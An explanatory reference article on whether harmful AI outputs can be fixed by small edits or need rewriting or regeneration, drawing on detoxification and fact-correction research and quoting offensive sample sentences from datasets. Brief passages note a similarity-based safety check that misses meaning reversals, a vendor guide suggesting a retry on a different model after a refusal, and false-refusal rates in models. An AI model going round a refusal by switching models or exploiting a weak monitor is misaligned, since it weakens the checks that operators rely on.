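# When harmful AI output can be fixed by local edits and when it must be regenerated

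## What it means to edit, rewrite or regenerate an output

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece as a likely continuation of the text so far. Some of what it writes is harmful, such as insults, false medical claims or instructions for making a weapon. The people who run the model can usually step in before anyone reads an answer. They can edit it by cutting or changing a few words, rewrite it by having an editor or a model write a new version, regenerate it by discarding it and asking the model again, or send nothing. Which of these is enough depends on where the harm is in the text and how much of the rest is worth keeping.

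Changing a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it writes, is a separate subject from changing its output. *FORGE* (2026), for example, adjusts the weights to stop a model from continuing a given prompt with toxic text.

### One bad answer and six ways to deal with it

Suppose someone asks a model how to talk to a colleague about missed deadlines, and the model gives this answer (the example is invented):

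> List the deadlines he missed before you talk to him. Your idiot colleague clearly doesn't care about his work, so call him out in front of the whole team.

The first sentence is decent advice. The second contains an insult, a guess about a stranger's motives, and a recommendation based on that guess.

| Operation | What might come out | Is the harmful draft in view? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a word | "List the deadlines he missed before you talk to him. Your colleague clearly doesn't care about his work, so call him out in front of the whole team." | Yes |
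| Replace a span | "List the deadlines he missed before you talk to him. Your colleague may be overloaded, so call him out in front of the whole team." | Yes |
| Rewrite the whole | "Make a list of the deadlines he missed. He doesn't seem committed to his work, so it may help to raise this openly at the next team meeting." | Yes |
| Regenerate from a midpoint | "List the deadlines he missed before you talk to him. Then find a quiet moment and ask him what got in the way." | Only the sound first sentence |
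| Regenerate from the request | "Ask him for a private chat, explain how the delays affect your own work, and agree on the next date together." | No |
| Refuse | "I can't help with this." | No new answer to write |

Other results are possible in most rows. A careful editor would produce a better rewrite, and a model given the same request again may well generate another insult.

A span is a continuous stretch of text, from one word to a few sentences. A local edit deletes or replaces marked spans and leaves everything else alone. The smallest local edit here deletes "idiot", but it leaves residual harm because the accusation and the plan to humiliate the man remain. The replacement in the second row uses fair words, but "so" now joins an excuse for the colleague to a reason for shaming him. Broader changes risk over-modification, which means changing more than is needed to remove the harm.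 Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, collected human judgements on both residual harm and over-modification.

Commercial tools offer similar options. Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions* describes those in a toolkit that checks model outputs, using the output "damn you!" as its example. The "fix" option returns "you!", "refrain" returns nothing, and "reask" sends the model an error message and asks for a correction. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes how customers can either block content or mask it. Microsoft has a correction feature that compares an answer with a source document and replaces the part that doesn't match, for example changing "SuperWidget v2.1" to "SuperWidget v2.2". Writing tools involve a similar choice even when no harm is involved. OpenAI's *Introducing canvas*, from 2024, describes training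 a model to make a targeted edit when the user has selected some text and otherwise to favour rewriting the whole text.

### Whether the writer can see the draft

The names in such menus can mislead. In the Guardrails AI example, "reask" produces a rewrite, although the name suggests a fresh start, because the error message gives the model the rejected text and a list of offending words. A rewrite is a new version of the whole output by a person or model that has read the harmful draft. A regeneration is a new answer to the original request, written without seeing that draft.

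*FactCorrector* (2026), a work on correcting factual errors in long answers, has notation that makes the difference plain. A language model *M* takes a request *x* and produces an output *y*. A critic produces feedback *f* on that output. A refining model *R* then takes all of them together:

- regeneration: *M*(*x*) → *y′*
- rewriting with feedback: *R*(*x*, *y*, *f*) → *y′*

Rewriting, unlike regenerating, takes the harmful draft *y* as an input. A language model chooses each word based on all the text before it, so the draft affects the result even when the model is instructed to change it.

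Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, measured the size of this effect in small models that write computer code. When a program failed its tests, one group of retries used only the original prompt, while the other groups also included the failed program. When the prompt included the failed program, 33 to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2 to 14% when it did not. The models had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and were tested only on code, so these figures may not apply to larger models or to other kinds of output, such as advice about colleagues.

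An earlier draft can also help. In *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026), a full earlier draft raised the number of correct answers on 198 problems from 92 to 118 (46.5% to 59.6%). A draft carries good material forward as well as bad, so revising a harmful output can preserve both the sound advice about listing deadlines and the contempt for the colleague.

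Partial regeneration tries to keep the good part of an output and replace the rest. The method in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) has a model write its reasoning in distinct steps, finds the first faulty step, cuts the chain just before it, and generates again from there. If step 5 is wrong, the model still sees steps 1 to 4 but nothing after them. One variant also adds a note on where the previous attempt first went wrong, so the model sees a description of the mistake. How far back to go is also a question of efficiency, since discarding pages of good output over one offensive comment is wasteful, as Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *BSAFE*.

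Regenerating an output discards the draft but keeps the request, which is sometimes the source of the problem. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes what happens when a monitoring program stops a model's answer partway through. Developers then have to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or clear the conversation, or the refusals will continue. Sending the same request to the same model usually produces another refusal, so the guidance recommends retrying on a different model.

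### A definition of "locally repairable"

To say that an output needs only a small edit, one has to fix what counts as small, what counts as harmless and what has to survive. The following working definition is this reference's own. An output *y* is locally repairable if there is some text *y′* for which all of these hold:

- *d*(*y*, *y′*) ≤ *k*, where *d* is the edit distance: the smallest number of words one must insert, delete or substitute to turn *y* into *y′*;
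- *H*(*y′*) ≤ *h*, where *H* is the harm that remains;
- *P*(*y*, *y′*) ≥ *c*, where *P* is preservation: how much of the original's legitimate meaning, intent and wording survives.

The answer about the colleague has 29 words. No change to a single word makes it harmless, so it is not repairable at *k* = 1. On any sensible choice of *h* and *c*, it is repairable at *k* = 4 by deleting "idiot", replacing "clearly doesn't" with "may well", and inserting "don't" before "call". The second sentence then becomes "Your colleague may well care about his work, so don't call him out in front of the whole team."

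The definition needs both *c* and *k*. Without *c*, any output would be repairable once *k* is as large as the output is long, because the editor could delete everything and an empty text harms nobody. For the answer here, that takes twenty-nine deletions. Even under a tighter *k*, the editor could delete the useful advice along with the insult and still pass. Without *k*, any harmless text that keeps enough of the content would count as a repair, even a complete rewrite that shares hardly a phrase with the draft, so the word "locally" would mean nothing.

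Whether an output needs more than a local edit therefore depends on what it must still contain. If only the tip about listing deadlines has to survive, deleting the second sentence is enough. If the answer must also say something about how to hold the conversation, that deletion removes too much and the four-word repair is better. If someone insists on keeping the recommendation to shame the man in public, no value of *k* helps, and neither does regeneration, because the new answer would have to contain the same recommendation. Local editing fails and a larger change succeeds only when a harmless text with enough of the legitimate content exists but is more than *k* edits away. The definition does not settle whether to reach that text by rewriting or by regenerating, which depends on how the draft affects whoever sees it.

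Research on detoxification, the rewriting of offensive text so that its meaning survives, usually combines such requirements into one score. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard method that rates each output from 0 to 1 on non-toxicity, similarity to the original and fluency, multiplies the three ratings, and averages the products over all outputs. An output rated zero on any one measure therefore scores zero, much as it would fail if it had to meet a separate threshold on each. But two equally fluent texts get the same score if one has 0.9 for non-toxicity and 0.6 for similarity and the other has the reverse, although the first has lost meaning and the second is still offensive.

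Weighted sums make the choice between similarity and toxicity reduction harder to see than separate thresholds do, though thresholds don make the choice any easier. Park compared localized edits with whole-sentence rewrites on 30 items and varied the weights. The localized edits won 86.7% of the comparisons when all the weight was on similarity and 23.3% when it was all on toxicity reduction.

### What stands in for harm and preservation

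Nobody can measure *H* and *P* directly from a text, so most studies use programs to estimate them. The usual program for harm is a toxicity classifier, which scores how offensive a text is likely to seem. The best known is Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that returns a number between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

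Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. They point out that the score doesn't measure how severe a text is or how many people would object to it, and doesn't account for who is speaking to whom. It also systematically misses hate that depends on background knowledge. Jigsaw retrained the model without notice, and when another team rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. An unedited output could therefore fail the threshold *h* one year and pass it the next. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

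A similarity score is the usual proxy for preservation. A program turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that related texts get similar lists. It then computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A cosine near 1 is supposed to mean that the texts have nearly the same meaning.

### Existing, finding, checking

The definition requires only that a repair exist. In practice, people may be unable to find it, or may find it and be unable to tell whether it worked.

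One of Park's items was the sentence "That was a dumb comment—think before you speak." Park marked "dumb" as the harmful word and instructed a small language model to rewrite only that word. The model replaced it with "thoughtful", which turns the criticism into praise and no longer fits the second half of the sentence. A different one-word edit, such as "hasty", would have worked. In ordinary use, a person or program has to locate the harm before the model can edit it, and may get it wrong.

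A similarity score is a poor guard against edits that change the meaning of a text. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested a working safety check that compares a reworded instruction with its original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. It raised no alarm for any of 56 rewordings that broke the meaning, and the lowest score was 0.83. One rewording changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The score mostly depends on how many words changed, and reversing an instruction can take only one, while a faithful rewording changes many. Local edits change few words by design, so they will score high even when they change the meaning.

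The scores carry some information about meaning across many outputs, but they are close to useless for a single edit in which one word flips the sense. Frias's test sets are small and come from one project, which limits the case against the scores, and the better embedding programs told reversals from paraphrases fairly well once Frias matched the pairs for shared wording. Protasov and colleagues found that, in five of nine languages, the plain cosine between the toxic original and its rewrite followed human judgements of content better than the other embedding-based measures they tried.

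Another language model could judge instead. Park tried two OpenAI models from 2024 on the same 60 pairs that human judges had compared. Where both the model and the humans had a clear preference, the models agreed with the human majority in 67% and 69% of cases, but mostly because models and humans both favoured the whole-sentence rewrites. After correcting for chance, agreement was about zero. Newer models may well do better. But until an operator has a check that works on the outputs in question, it can be reasonable to discard an answer that a four-word edit would have fixed.

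### Where harm can sit

How hard each of these steps is depends on where the harm is. It can be in a word, like "idiot", or in a single claim, a statement that is true or false on its own, such as the assertion that the colleague doesn't care about his work. It can also be in reasoning, where one claim depends on another. The advice to call him out depends on the assertion about his attitude and is unsupported without it. Implicit harm has no offensive word to mark, because it lies in what a text implies, presupposes, selects or leaves out. The answer about the colleague, for example, leaves out every explanation for a missed deadline except bad character. Harm can also belong to a text as a whole, as in a working recipe for a poison in which every sentence, taken alone, could come from a chemistry textbook.

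## Offensive words: when deleting or replacing them is enough

An offence is separable when deleting or replacing the offensive words removes the insult and keeps the message. In the answer about the missed deadlines, for example, an editor can delete "idiot" and lose nothing useful. *Text Detoxification as Style Transfer in English and Hindi* (2024) describes both operations. An editor can delete a word that was merely added to a sentence, as in "shit, I might have it", or use a milder phrase that keeps the excitement, such as "oh goodness" for "holy shit".

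An offensive word's role in its sentence is a fair guide to whether it can be removed cleanly. In "what exactly is your fucking problem here?", the swearing only adds force. In "some idiots no longer believe in national sovereignty", the word "idiots" tells the reader who the sentence is about, and "people" can do that too. In "they simply are too stupid to do otherwise", the insult is the claim itself, and little is left without it. For *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) paid crowd workers to rewrite thousands of sentences, including these. A small change was enough to fix each of the first two, but nobody who tried the third managed to rewrite it.

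The guide isn't perfect. In "Economies of Venezuela, Iraq, etc still shit", the rude word makes the whole claim, but replacing it with "bad" keeps nearly the same meaning. This works because English has many polite words for a bad economy, though it has fewer for contempt.

Some tools assume that the offensive part of a text can be separated from the rest. *LaSEr-Edit* (2024) prompts a model to mark the smallest spans whose change or deletion would make a text non-toxic, and to return an empty list if it finds none. An empty list could therefore mean either that the text is harmless or that its hostility doesn't come from any short phrase.

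### Finding the words

People often disagree about which part of a text is offensive. In *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions*, Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022) asked three raters to highlight the toxic parts of each of about 11,000 online comments. At least half of an earlier group of raters had found each comment toxic. The new raters could also tick a box to say that a comment wasn't toxic, or that they would have to highlight all of it. In about 5,000 of the comments, no two raters highlighted any of the same text.

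Some of those comments may not be toxic. When five raters judged each of 87 comments from the collection, a majority called only 51 toxic. In other cases the whole comment is hostile, as in a complaint about "all these Portlanders moving to California and ruining the culture".

Where the raters agreed on the words, they had usually marked less than a fifth of the comment. A small edit could remove those words, but it wouldn't always remove the harm. One commenter tells another that "survival of the fittest would not have produced you" and that only welfare keeps them alive. The raters agreed on "weak blood" and "Loser". Deleting both would still leave the message that the other person ought to have died.

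### What crowd workers changed and what they gave up on

Logacheva and colleagues started with 21,000 short toxic sentences, 7,000 each from Reddit, Twitter and a collection of comments released by Jigsaw. They asked three workers to make each sentence inoffensive while keeping its meaning. A worker could instead press "I can't rewrite the text" and give a reason: the text was meaningless, it wasn't offensive, or removing the offence would change the meaning. Other workers then compared each rewrite with its original and checked it for remaining offence. The team paid for a rewrite only if it passed both checks, and for a "can't rewrite" answer only if another worker agreed.

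At least one rewrite was accepted for 12,610 sentences, or 60%. The other 40% weren't necessarily beyond repair, since they include gibberish, sentences that workers didn't find offensive, and sentences for which every attempted rewrite was bad.

The reasons workers gave are also unreliable. Some of the sentences they marked as too toxic to rewrite do fit the description, such as "xman is either an idiot or a psychopath or maybe both". Another, "obviously feminists cant be good mothers or wives", has no rude word to remove, and that kind of harm needs separate treatment. But workers gave unclear content as the reason for a sentence beginning "you have to be a complete idiot to be supporting the gop ticket", which is clear but hard to rewrite because its main point is the insult.

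In the accepted rewrites, workers made an average of 1.36 changes per sentence, counting each deleted, inserted or replaced run of neighbouring words as one change, and the average sentence shrank from 12.1 words to 10.4. Nobody had told them to keep their edits small. The 1.36 changes include corrections to typing errors and punctuation, which had nothing to do with the offence. Some workers also replaced neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms, a minor form of over-modification.

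Deleting or replacing the most common swear words made up 28% of the changes to Reddit sentences, 22% for Twitter and 3% for the Jigsaw comments. These shares don't include changes to "moron" and "stupid", which weren't on the short list of swear words. The Jigsaw comments were also the hardest to fix, with 44% ending up with an accepted rewrite, compared with 66% for Twitter and 71% for Reddit. This pattern would fit with plain swearing being easier to separate from a message than other insults are, but three sources are too few to establish a rule.

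When people could remove the offence from a short sentence and keep its meaning, they usually needed only one or two changes. The average covers only these successful repairs, so it doesn't show how many toxic sentences can be repaired.

### Why a list of bad words does badly

If one or two changes are enough, a program with a list of swear words might be able to make them. Logacheva and colleagues tested this on 200 sentences. Six language researchers, three per output, judged whether the result was non-toxic, kept the meaning and read fluently. The table gives the share of outputs that passed and, in the last column, the joint score from automatic measures of the same three qualities on the full test set.

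| Method | Non-toxic | Same meaning | Fluent | All three | Automatic joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete swear words | 0.785 | 0.445 | 0.365 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Replace toxic words (CondBERT) | 0.935 | 0.25 | 0.615 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Paraphrase the sentence (ParaGeDi) | 0.93 | 0.415 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Rewriter trained on the workers' edits | 0.83 | 0.925 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Deleting or replacing offensive words can break a sentence or change its meaning. Given "at least one party gives a crap about humans after birth", the deletion program left "gives a about humans". CondBERT, which must fill the gap, produced "gives a whole story about humans". It also changed "your types of examples are idiotic" to the compliment "your types of examples are very interesting". For these sentences, the trained rewriter produced "cares about humans" and "not good". Deletion also misses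 offensive words that aren't on its list, so it left "stupidly inflammatory" unchanged.

I don't think the gap between 0.21 and 0.76 shows that rewriting is better than editing, because the trained rewriter learned from workers who mostly made small edits. Changing "gives a crap" to "cares" takes two deletions and one substitution, well within what a local edit allows. The deletion program had no way to identify which small edit the sentence needed.

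The test was also easier than practical use, because the team had first gone through the test set by hand and removed sentences that couldn't be detoxified. The 0.76 is therefore a success rate on repairable text. A system working on everything that a toxicity classifier flags would also encounter sentences that can't be repaired.

The last column of the table shows that automatic evaluation can mislead. Logacheva and colleagues found almost no correlation between the automatic joint score and the assessors' joint verdicts. CondBERT did worst with the assessors, but its automatic score was close to the best. The deletion program's outputs averaged 0.93 on automatic similarity, but the assessors judged that fewer than half kept the meaning.

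*Text Detoxification* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used similar measures on the same test set and got an odder result. Human rewrites scored 65.4 out of 100, below the 67.8 of a model trained on such rewrites. The model's outputs were toxic more often, but they stayed closer to the originals (a similarity of 85.8, against 77.3 for the human rewrites), which more than made up for it in the score. A difference of two or three points on such a scale is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

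### A span edit and a free rewrite side by side

Park tested whether small edits are worse than broad ones by making both to each of 60 English texts and asking people which they preferred. Park chose half of the texts, avoiding slurs. The other half came from HateXplain, a collection of social media posts in which annotators marked the words that led them to call a post hateful or offensive.

Park had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write two versions of each text. For the span edit, Park gave the model the harmful words and told it to rewrite only those. For the free rewrite, the model could change the whole sentence. Thirty-one people each compared all 60 pairs without knowing which version was which, making 1,860 judgements. Park counted a version as the winner of a pair if more people chose it than chose the other version or "no clear difference".

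| Park's grouping | Span edit preferred | Free rewrite preferred | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Strong" (30 texts) | 14 | 13 | 3 |
| "Mild" (30 texts) | 1 | 26 | 3 |
| All 60 | 15 | 39 | 6 |

Free rewrites won overall, but almost entirely because of the mild group. Excluding undecided items, span edits won on 52% of the strong texts and 4% of the mild ones. If the grouping made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 8,000 tries. The result is surprising because one might expect worse abuse to need broader changes.

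Judges who chose the free rewrite most often said that the span edit hadn't removed enough of the harm (36%) or that the rewrite reduced toxicity more effectively (29%). Those who chose the span edit mostly said that the rewrite had changed too much (42%) or that the edit kept the meaning better (27%). Three of Park's examples show how edits can leave harm behind and how rewrites can change too much.

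In one example, the original was "You're a fucking waste of space." The span edit deleted the swear word and left "You're a waste of space", while the free rewrite was "You don't seem to be contributing much right now." The rewrite won by 25 votes to 4. The swear word had only added force to the claim that somebody is worthless, so deleting it left that claim in place. The rewrite replaced the claim with one about what the person is doing at the moment. Whether that kept the meaning depends on whether one thinks the insult contained a fair criticism.

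Another text read "You're a liar and a fraud. Everyone knows you're fake." The free rewrite went too far by dropping the accusation, raising the possibility of a misunderstanding and offering to clear things up. The judges preferred the span edit by 23 to 8: "You're not being entirely honest, and some might have concerns about your authenticity." But this edit is large. It takes eleven word changes and keeps only "You're" and "and" from the original ten words. "Span-guided" describes the instruction the model received, and the resulting edit can be any size. If the most abusive posts also had the most marked words, their span edits had the most room to improve the text, which might explain part of the result in the strong group, though this is a guess.

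In the mild example about the "dumb comment", judges preferred the broader rewrite to the one-word edit to "thoughtful" by 26 to 4. They mainly cited meaning, which small edits are supposed to preserve, and fluency. *Civil Rephrases Of Toxic Texts With Self-Supervised Transformers* (2021) had already named the one-word edit's failure "position reversal". The paper listed it alongside hallucination and "supererogation", which means doing more than the task required.

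### What the study can and can't settle

The strong and mild labels aren't a scale of severity. Park labeled HateXplain's hate speech strong and its merely offensive posts mild, and sorted the remaining texts by hand. Nobody else checked the grouping. Park says the result shouldn't determine how a system handles future texts.

The two prompts also set different goals. The goal in the free prompt was a "respectful and appropriate" sentence, while the goal in the span prompt was a "non-toxic" one. Being respectful is a higher standard. "You're a waste of space" arguably has no toxic word left in it, but nobody would call it respectful. Some of the preference for free rewrites may therefore come from this difference in goals, and a fairer test would use the same goal in both prompts.

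Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a small model from 2024, and a current leading model would be much less likely to make mistakes like turning "dumb" into "thoughtful". However, Qwen had the advantage of being given the harmful spans instead of having to find them. The study also doesn't test regeneration, because the model could see the offensive sentence in the free rewrite as well as in the span edit.

The weighted score that Park tried as a stand-in for the judges was

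*Q* = *λ* · Δ*T* + (1 − *λ*) · *S*

where Δ*T* is the drop in Perspective's toxicity score, *S* is a measure of similarity to the original, and *λ* is a weight between 0 and 1. On the 30 HateXplain texts, span edits averaged 0.424 for Δ*T* and 0.911 for *S*, and free rewrites averaged 0.527 and 0.862. The free rewrites lead by 0.103 on toxicity and trail by 0.049 on similarity. Setting 0.103*λ* equal to 0.049(1 − *λ*) gives *λ* ≈ 0.32 as the point where the two averages tie.

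The item-by-item results show the same pattern. Span edits won 70% of the comparisons at *λ* = 0.2 and 43% at *λ* = 0.4. A researcher who chose *λ* = 0.5 to be neutral would therefore favour free rewrites, because the two versions differ more in toxicity score than in similarity score.

Park ran five small models on 300 HateXplain posts, and at *λ* = 0.6 the score favored free rewrites for all of them, in 63% to 79% of comparisons. The results did not reproduce a clear difference between hateful and merely offensive posts. Span edits did 8 percentage points better on hate speech than on offensive posts for one model, and 6 points worse for another.

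The two OpenAI models that Park used as judges also missed the pattern. One chose the free rewrite for 42 of the texts and the other for 46. Among the texts on which each model had a clear preference, the share where it preferred span edits differed by 2 or 3 percentage points between the strong and mild groups, compared with 48 points for the human judges.

### How much newer models change

Unless constrained, language models tend to change far more than crowd workers do. In *AraDetox*, El-Haj (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash detoxify 10,500 Arabic social media posts averaging 13 words. Even when the output was meant to be in standard Arabic, GPT-5's rewrites differed from the originals by about 12 word changes on average, and Gemini's by nearly 15. Several of the source collections contain posts in dialect, so some of these changes may be translation. In one example, "No, you are the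 dog, you pig" became a sentence telling the other person their behavior was unacceptable.

El-Haj concludes that detoxification can't be reduced to swapping words and needs broader reformulation. Human reviewers found that the rewrites largely kept the original meaning, so a broad rewrite can work. But the study doesn't show that these posts needed one, because nobody tried a minimal edit on them. Yu and colleagues criticize large models for often restructuring a whole text and losing meaning that they could have kept.

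Excessive politeness is a common form of this. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer whose furious complaint about a slow delivery is rewritten so courteously that the shop's agent misunderstands how upset the customer is. In the paper's evaluation, people compared 100 pairs of rewrites, one keeping the original mood and the other very polite, and preferred the first in 79 cases. They were asked which version better preserved the writer's intent, which somewhat favors the first. Still, insults can be removed from an angry message without removing the anger.

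The same study tested how well removing toxic words works, using 17 language models and sentences in which people had labelled those words. GPT-4o removed 97% of the words, and a classifier judged 88% of its rewritten sentences non-toxic. The figures were 98% and 81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 94% and 73% for OpenAI's o1. Some of the gap between the two measures is probably classifier error, because the classifier also tends to flag rewrites that are merely angry. In conversations with several turns, where hostility often builds up across messages without depending on any single word, even the best models scored below 56% on the classifier's measure.

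### Texts that nobody rewrote

The sentences that people discard when building detoxification datasets may not show how often offence is inseparable from meaning, because some datasets exclude the worst content before annotation. Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, include only vulgar or profane language, not deep insults or hatred towards people. Even so, their German annotators could detoxify only 1,103 of 3,521 sentences. Wang and colleagues also removed hate speech before they began. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Loop*, built a dataset entirely from hate speech, using GPT-4o mini instead of human workers.

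| Dataset | Texts considered | Texts rewritten | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Chinese | 5,132 | 1,556 | 30% |
| Dementieva and colleagues, German | 3,521 | 1,103 | 31% |
| Dementieva and colleagues, Amharic | 2,995 | 1,000 | 33% |
| Dementieva and colleagues, Hindi | 2,328 | 1,007 | 43% |
| Dementieva and colleagues, Arabic | 2,100 | 1,181 | 56% |
| Logacheva and colleagues, English | 21,000 | 12,610 | 60% |
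| Yuan and colleagues, English hate speech | 11,905 | 8,276 | 70% |
| Dementieva and colleagues, Chinese | 1,380 | 1,000 | 72% |
| El-Haj, Arabic | 10,500 | 10,500 | 100% |

The shares run from 30% to 100% and don't follow the severity of the material. The dataset made up entirely of hate speech has one of the highest. The shares mostly reflect how each team picked its texts and whether a text could be left without a rewrite. For the Chinese part of their collection, Dementieva and colleagues chose comments with one to five known toxic words that made up less than half of the text, which is close to selecting comments whose offensive words can be separated from the rest. The project used 1,000 pairs per language, so the round numbers for Chinese and Amharic may also reflect a quota. El-Haj treated refusals and summaries as invalid and regenerated them until every post had a rewrite.

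Wang and colleagues filtered their material for mild toxicity before annotators began correcting the rewrites. The annotators still discarded 2,856 of the 5,132 sentences as too toxic and another 709 as not toxic. "Too toxic" was a judgement about what belonged in the dataset, and doesn't mean that the annotators had looked for a harmless version of each sentence and found none.

The losses in the hate speech dataset came instead from refusals by GPT-4o mini, which declined to rewrite 4,103 of the posts. A different prompt recovered 474 of them. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the rest may be meaningless or "inherently irredeemable", but a refusal is poor evidence of that, because models often refuse such requests for reasons unrelated to whether the text can be fixed. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models and found refusal rates from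 3% to 32%.

The successful rewrites also call for some caution. GPT-4o mini was supposed to check them for lost meaning and remaining toxicity. But subtracting the refusals and adding back the recovered posts gives exactly 8,276, the size of the finished dataset, so the model apparently didn't reject any of its own rewrites.

The dataset is still useful for comparing hate speech with ordinary rudeness. On its test posts, a program that deletes toxic words raised the share a classifier called non-toxic from 31% to 65%, so deletion cleared about half of the posts that had been flagged. On the sentences that Logacheva and colleagues used, deletion raised the share from 2% to 81%, clearing about four-fifths of those flagged. The two programs may have used different word lists, and the second test set contained no irreparable sentences. But the direction of the difference makes sense, because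 hate speech more often contains a claim about a group of people, and deleting the slur leaves that claim in place.

### When no faithful version exists

Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, call a text "non-detoxifiable" if nobody can detoxify it without changing its meaning. Their system, DetoxLLM, rewrites such texts anyway, and a separate program warns the user if the rewrite seems to differ in meaning from the original. This is more honest than presenting the rewrite as a paraphrase, and more useful than giving the user no rewrite.

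The warning can be wrong, because the program that produces it makes mistakes. Khondaker and colleagues tested the program on ordinary pairs from *ParaDetox* and on DetoxLLM's rewrites of sentences that the crowd workers had given up on. They counted every rewrite of those sentences as a change of meaning. By this standard, the program was right 82.7% of the time. Some of its apparent errors may be the workers' mistakes, since a sentence they gave up on may still have a civil version.

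DetoxLLM also tends to change too much. When Yu and colleagues ran it on the *ParaDetox* test sentences, a classifier labelled 95% of its outputs non-toxic, about the same as for the human rewrites, but their average similarity to the originals was 59 out of 100, against 77 for the human ones. Khondaker and colleagues accept some loss of meaning in order to remove the toxicity. Human raters judged 67.5% of DetoxLLM's rewrites of repairable texts to be non-toxic and faithful, compared with 40.6% for the *ParaDetox* model.

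Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on who wrote the text. Nearly all the texts in these datasets are posts written by people, and an editor has a reason to preserve the opinion in a person's post, however unpleasant. That is why "they simply are too stupid to do otherwise" counts as irreparable. If a language model had put the same sentence into an answer about why a town voted against a new bypass, there would be no person's opinion to preserve. An editor could delete the sentence and keep the rest of the answer, provided nothing else in it relied on the voters being stupid.

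## Single false statements: correcting one claim and keeping the rest

A false statement can be polite. A toxicity classifier would rate "take 50 mg twice a day" and "take 500 mg twice a day" as equally harmless, and nothing in the wording shows which is wrong. Someone who knows the right dose can correct the sentence by changing one number, so the hard part is knowing the dose. Fact-correction editors are programs that check a text's claims against outside sources and change only the claims that fail.

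### Five steps from draft to correction

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) described an editor whose design is still in use. *FastDC* (2026) follows the same workflow, for example changing a museum's opening year from 1997 to 1998 and leaving the rest of the sentence alone. RARR can edit finished text from any source. PaLM, a Google language model, carries out most of the steps, prompted with a few worked examples. One of these is a short text about the nose, which claims that airflow switches between the nostrils and that this happens about every 45 minutes during sleep.

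1. The model writes questions that cover the claims in the text, such as how often the nostrils switch. It does this three times and pools the questions, because one attempt may miss a claim.
2. A search engine finds five web pages for each question, and a ranking program keeps the most relevant passage of four sentences. In the example, the passage reports that the switch happens about every two hours on average.
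3. The model works out what answer the text gives to the question and what answer the passage gives. If the two agree, the text stays as it is. Here they don't.
4. The model names the span that is wrong and then writes a new version that changes as little else as possible. "45 minutes" becomes "2 hours".
5. A length check throws out any edit that changes more than 50 characters, or more than half the length of the text.

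The system repeats steps 3 to 5 for every passage, each time working on the latest edited version of the text. Step 5 serves the same purpose as *k* in the definition of "locally repairable", but it uses characters instead of words.

The third step keeps the editor from changing claims that are already fine. When Gao and colleagues switched it off, the editor changed "ocean currents" to "ballast water" in a sentence about how a starfish had reached the Great Barrier Reef. The passage the editor had found was about invasive species in general and didn't contradict the original sentence.

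Even in the nostril example, the editor fixed the number but kept a detail that its evidence doesn't support. The corrected sentence is still about sleep, while the evidence passage gives a general average and doesn't mention sleep.

### Measuring attribution and preservation

Gao and colleagues score an edit on two things. The first is attribution, meaning how much of the edited text the evidence supports. A human rater gives a sentence 1 if a reader would accept it with "according to this evidence" in front, and 0 otherwise. For an edited text *y* and a set of evidence *A*:

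- *Attr*(*y*, *A*) = the average rating over all sentences in *y*

The second is preservation. A rater gives 1 if the edit completely keeps the intent of the original *x*, and 0 if it doesn't. A program then computes *Lev*(*x*, *y*), the edit distance from *x* to *y*, counted in characters instead of words. Together these give:

- *Pres*(*x*, *y*) = intent rating × max(1 − *Lev*(*x*, *y*) / length of *x*, 0)

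The nostril text has 170 characters, and changing "45 minutes" to "2 hours" takes seven character edits. If the rater agrees that the edit kept the text's intent, preservation is 1 − 7/170, or about 0.96.

The final score is the harmonic mean of the two:

- *F1* = 2 × *Attr* × *Pres* / (*Attr* + *Pres*)

The harmonic mean of attribution and preservation is harder to cheat than their ordinary average. An editor that replaced the whole text with a copied web page would score 1 for attribution, because the page supports everything copied from it, and 0 for preservation. The ordinary average would be 0.5, but the harmonic mean would be 0.

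Gao and colleagues tested RARR on 150 texts of each of three kinds. All figures in the table are out of 100.

| Kind of text | Attribution before | Attribution after | Intent kept | Characters kept | *F1* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions | 35.4 | 43.4 | 90.0 | 89.6 | 57.0 |
| Chains of reasoning | 24.5 | 31.5 | 92.6 | 89.9 | 45.9 |
| Replies in a conversation | 13.2 | 28.3 | 95.6 | 80.2 | 41.5 |

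The editor RARR kept the original intent at least 90% of the time and changed 10% to 20% of the text. Gao and colleagues report that attribution rose by up to 13 points, although their figures for conversations show a gain of 15. In all three groups of text, most sentences still lacked full support after editing. An older editor, EFEC, raised attribution on the factual answers to 48.3 but kept the intent of only 16% of them, often because it squeezed a whole passage into one sentence.

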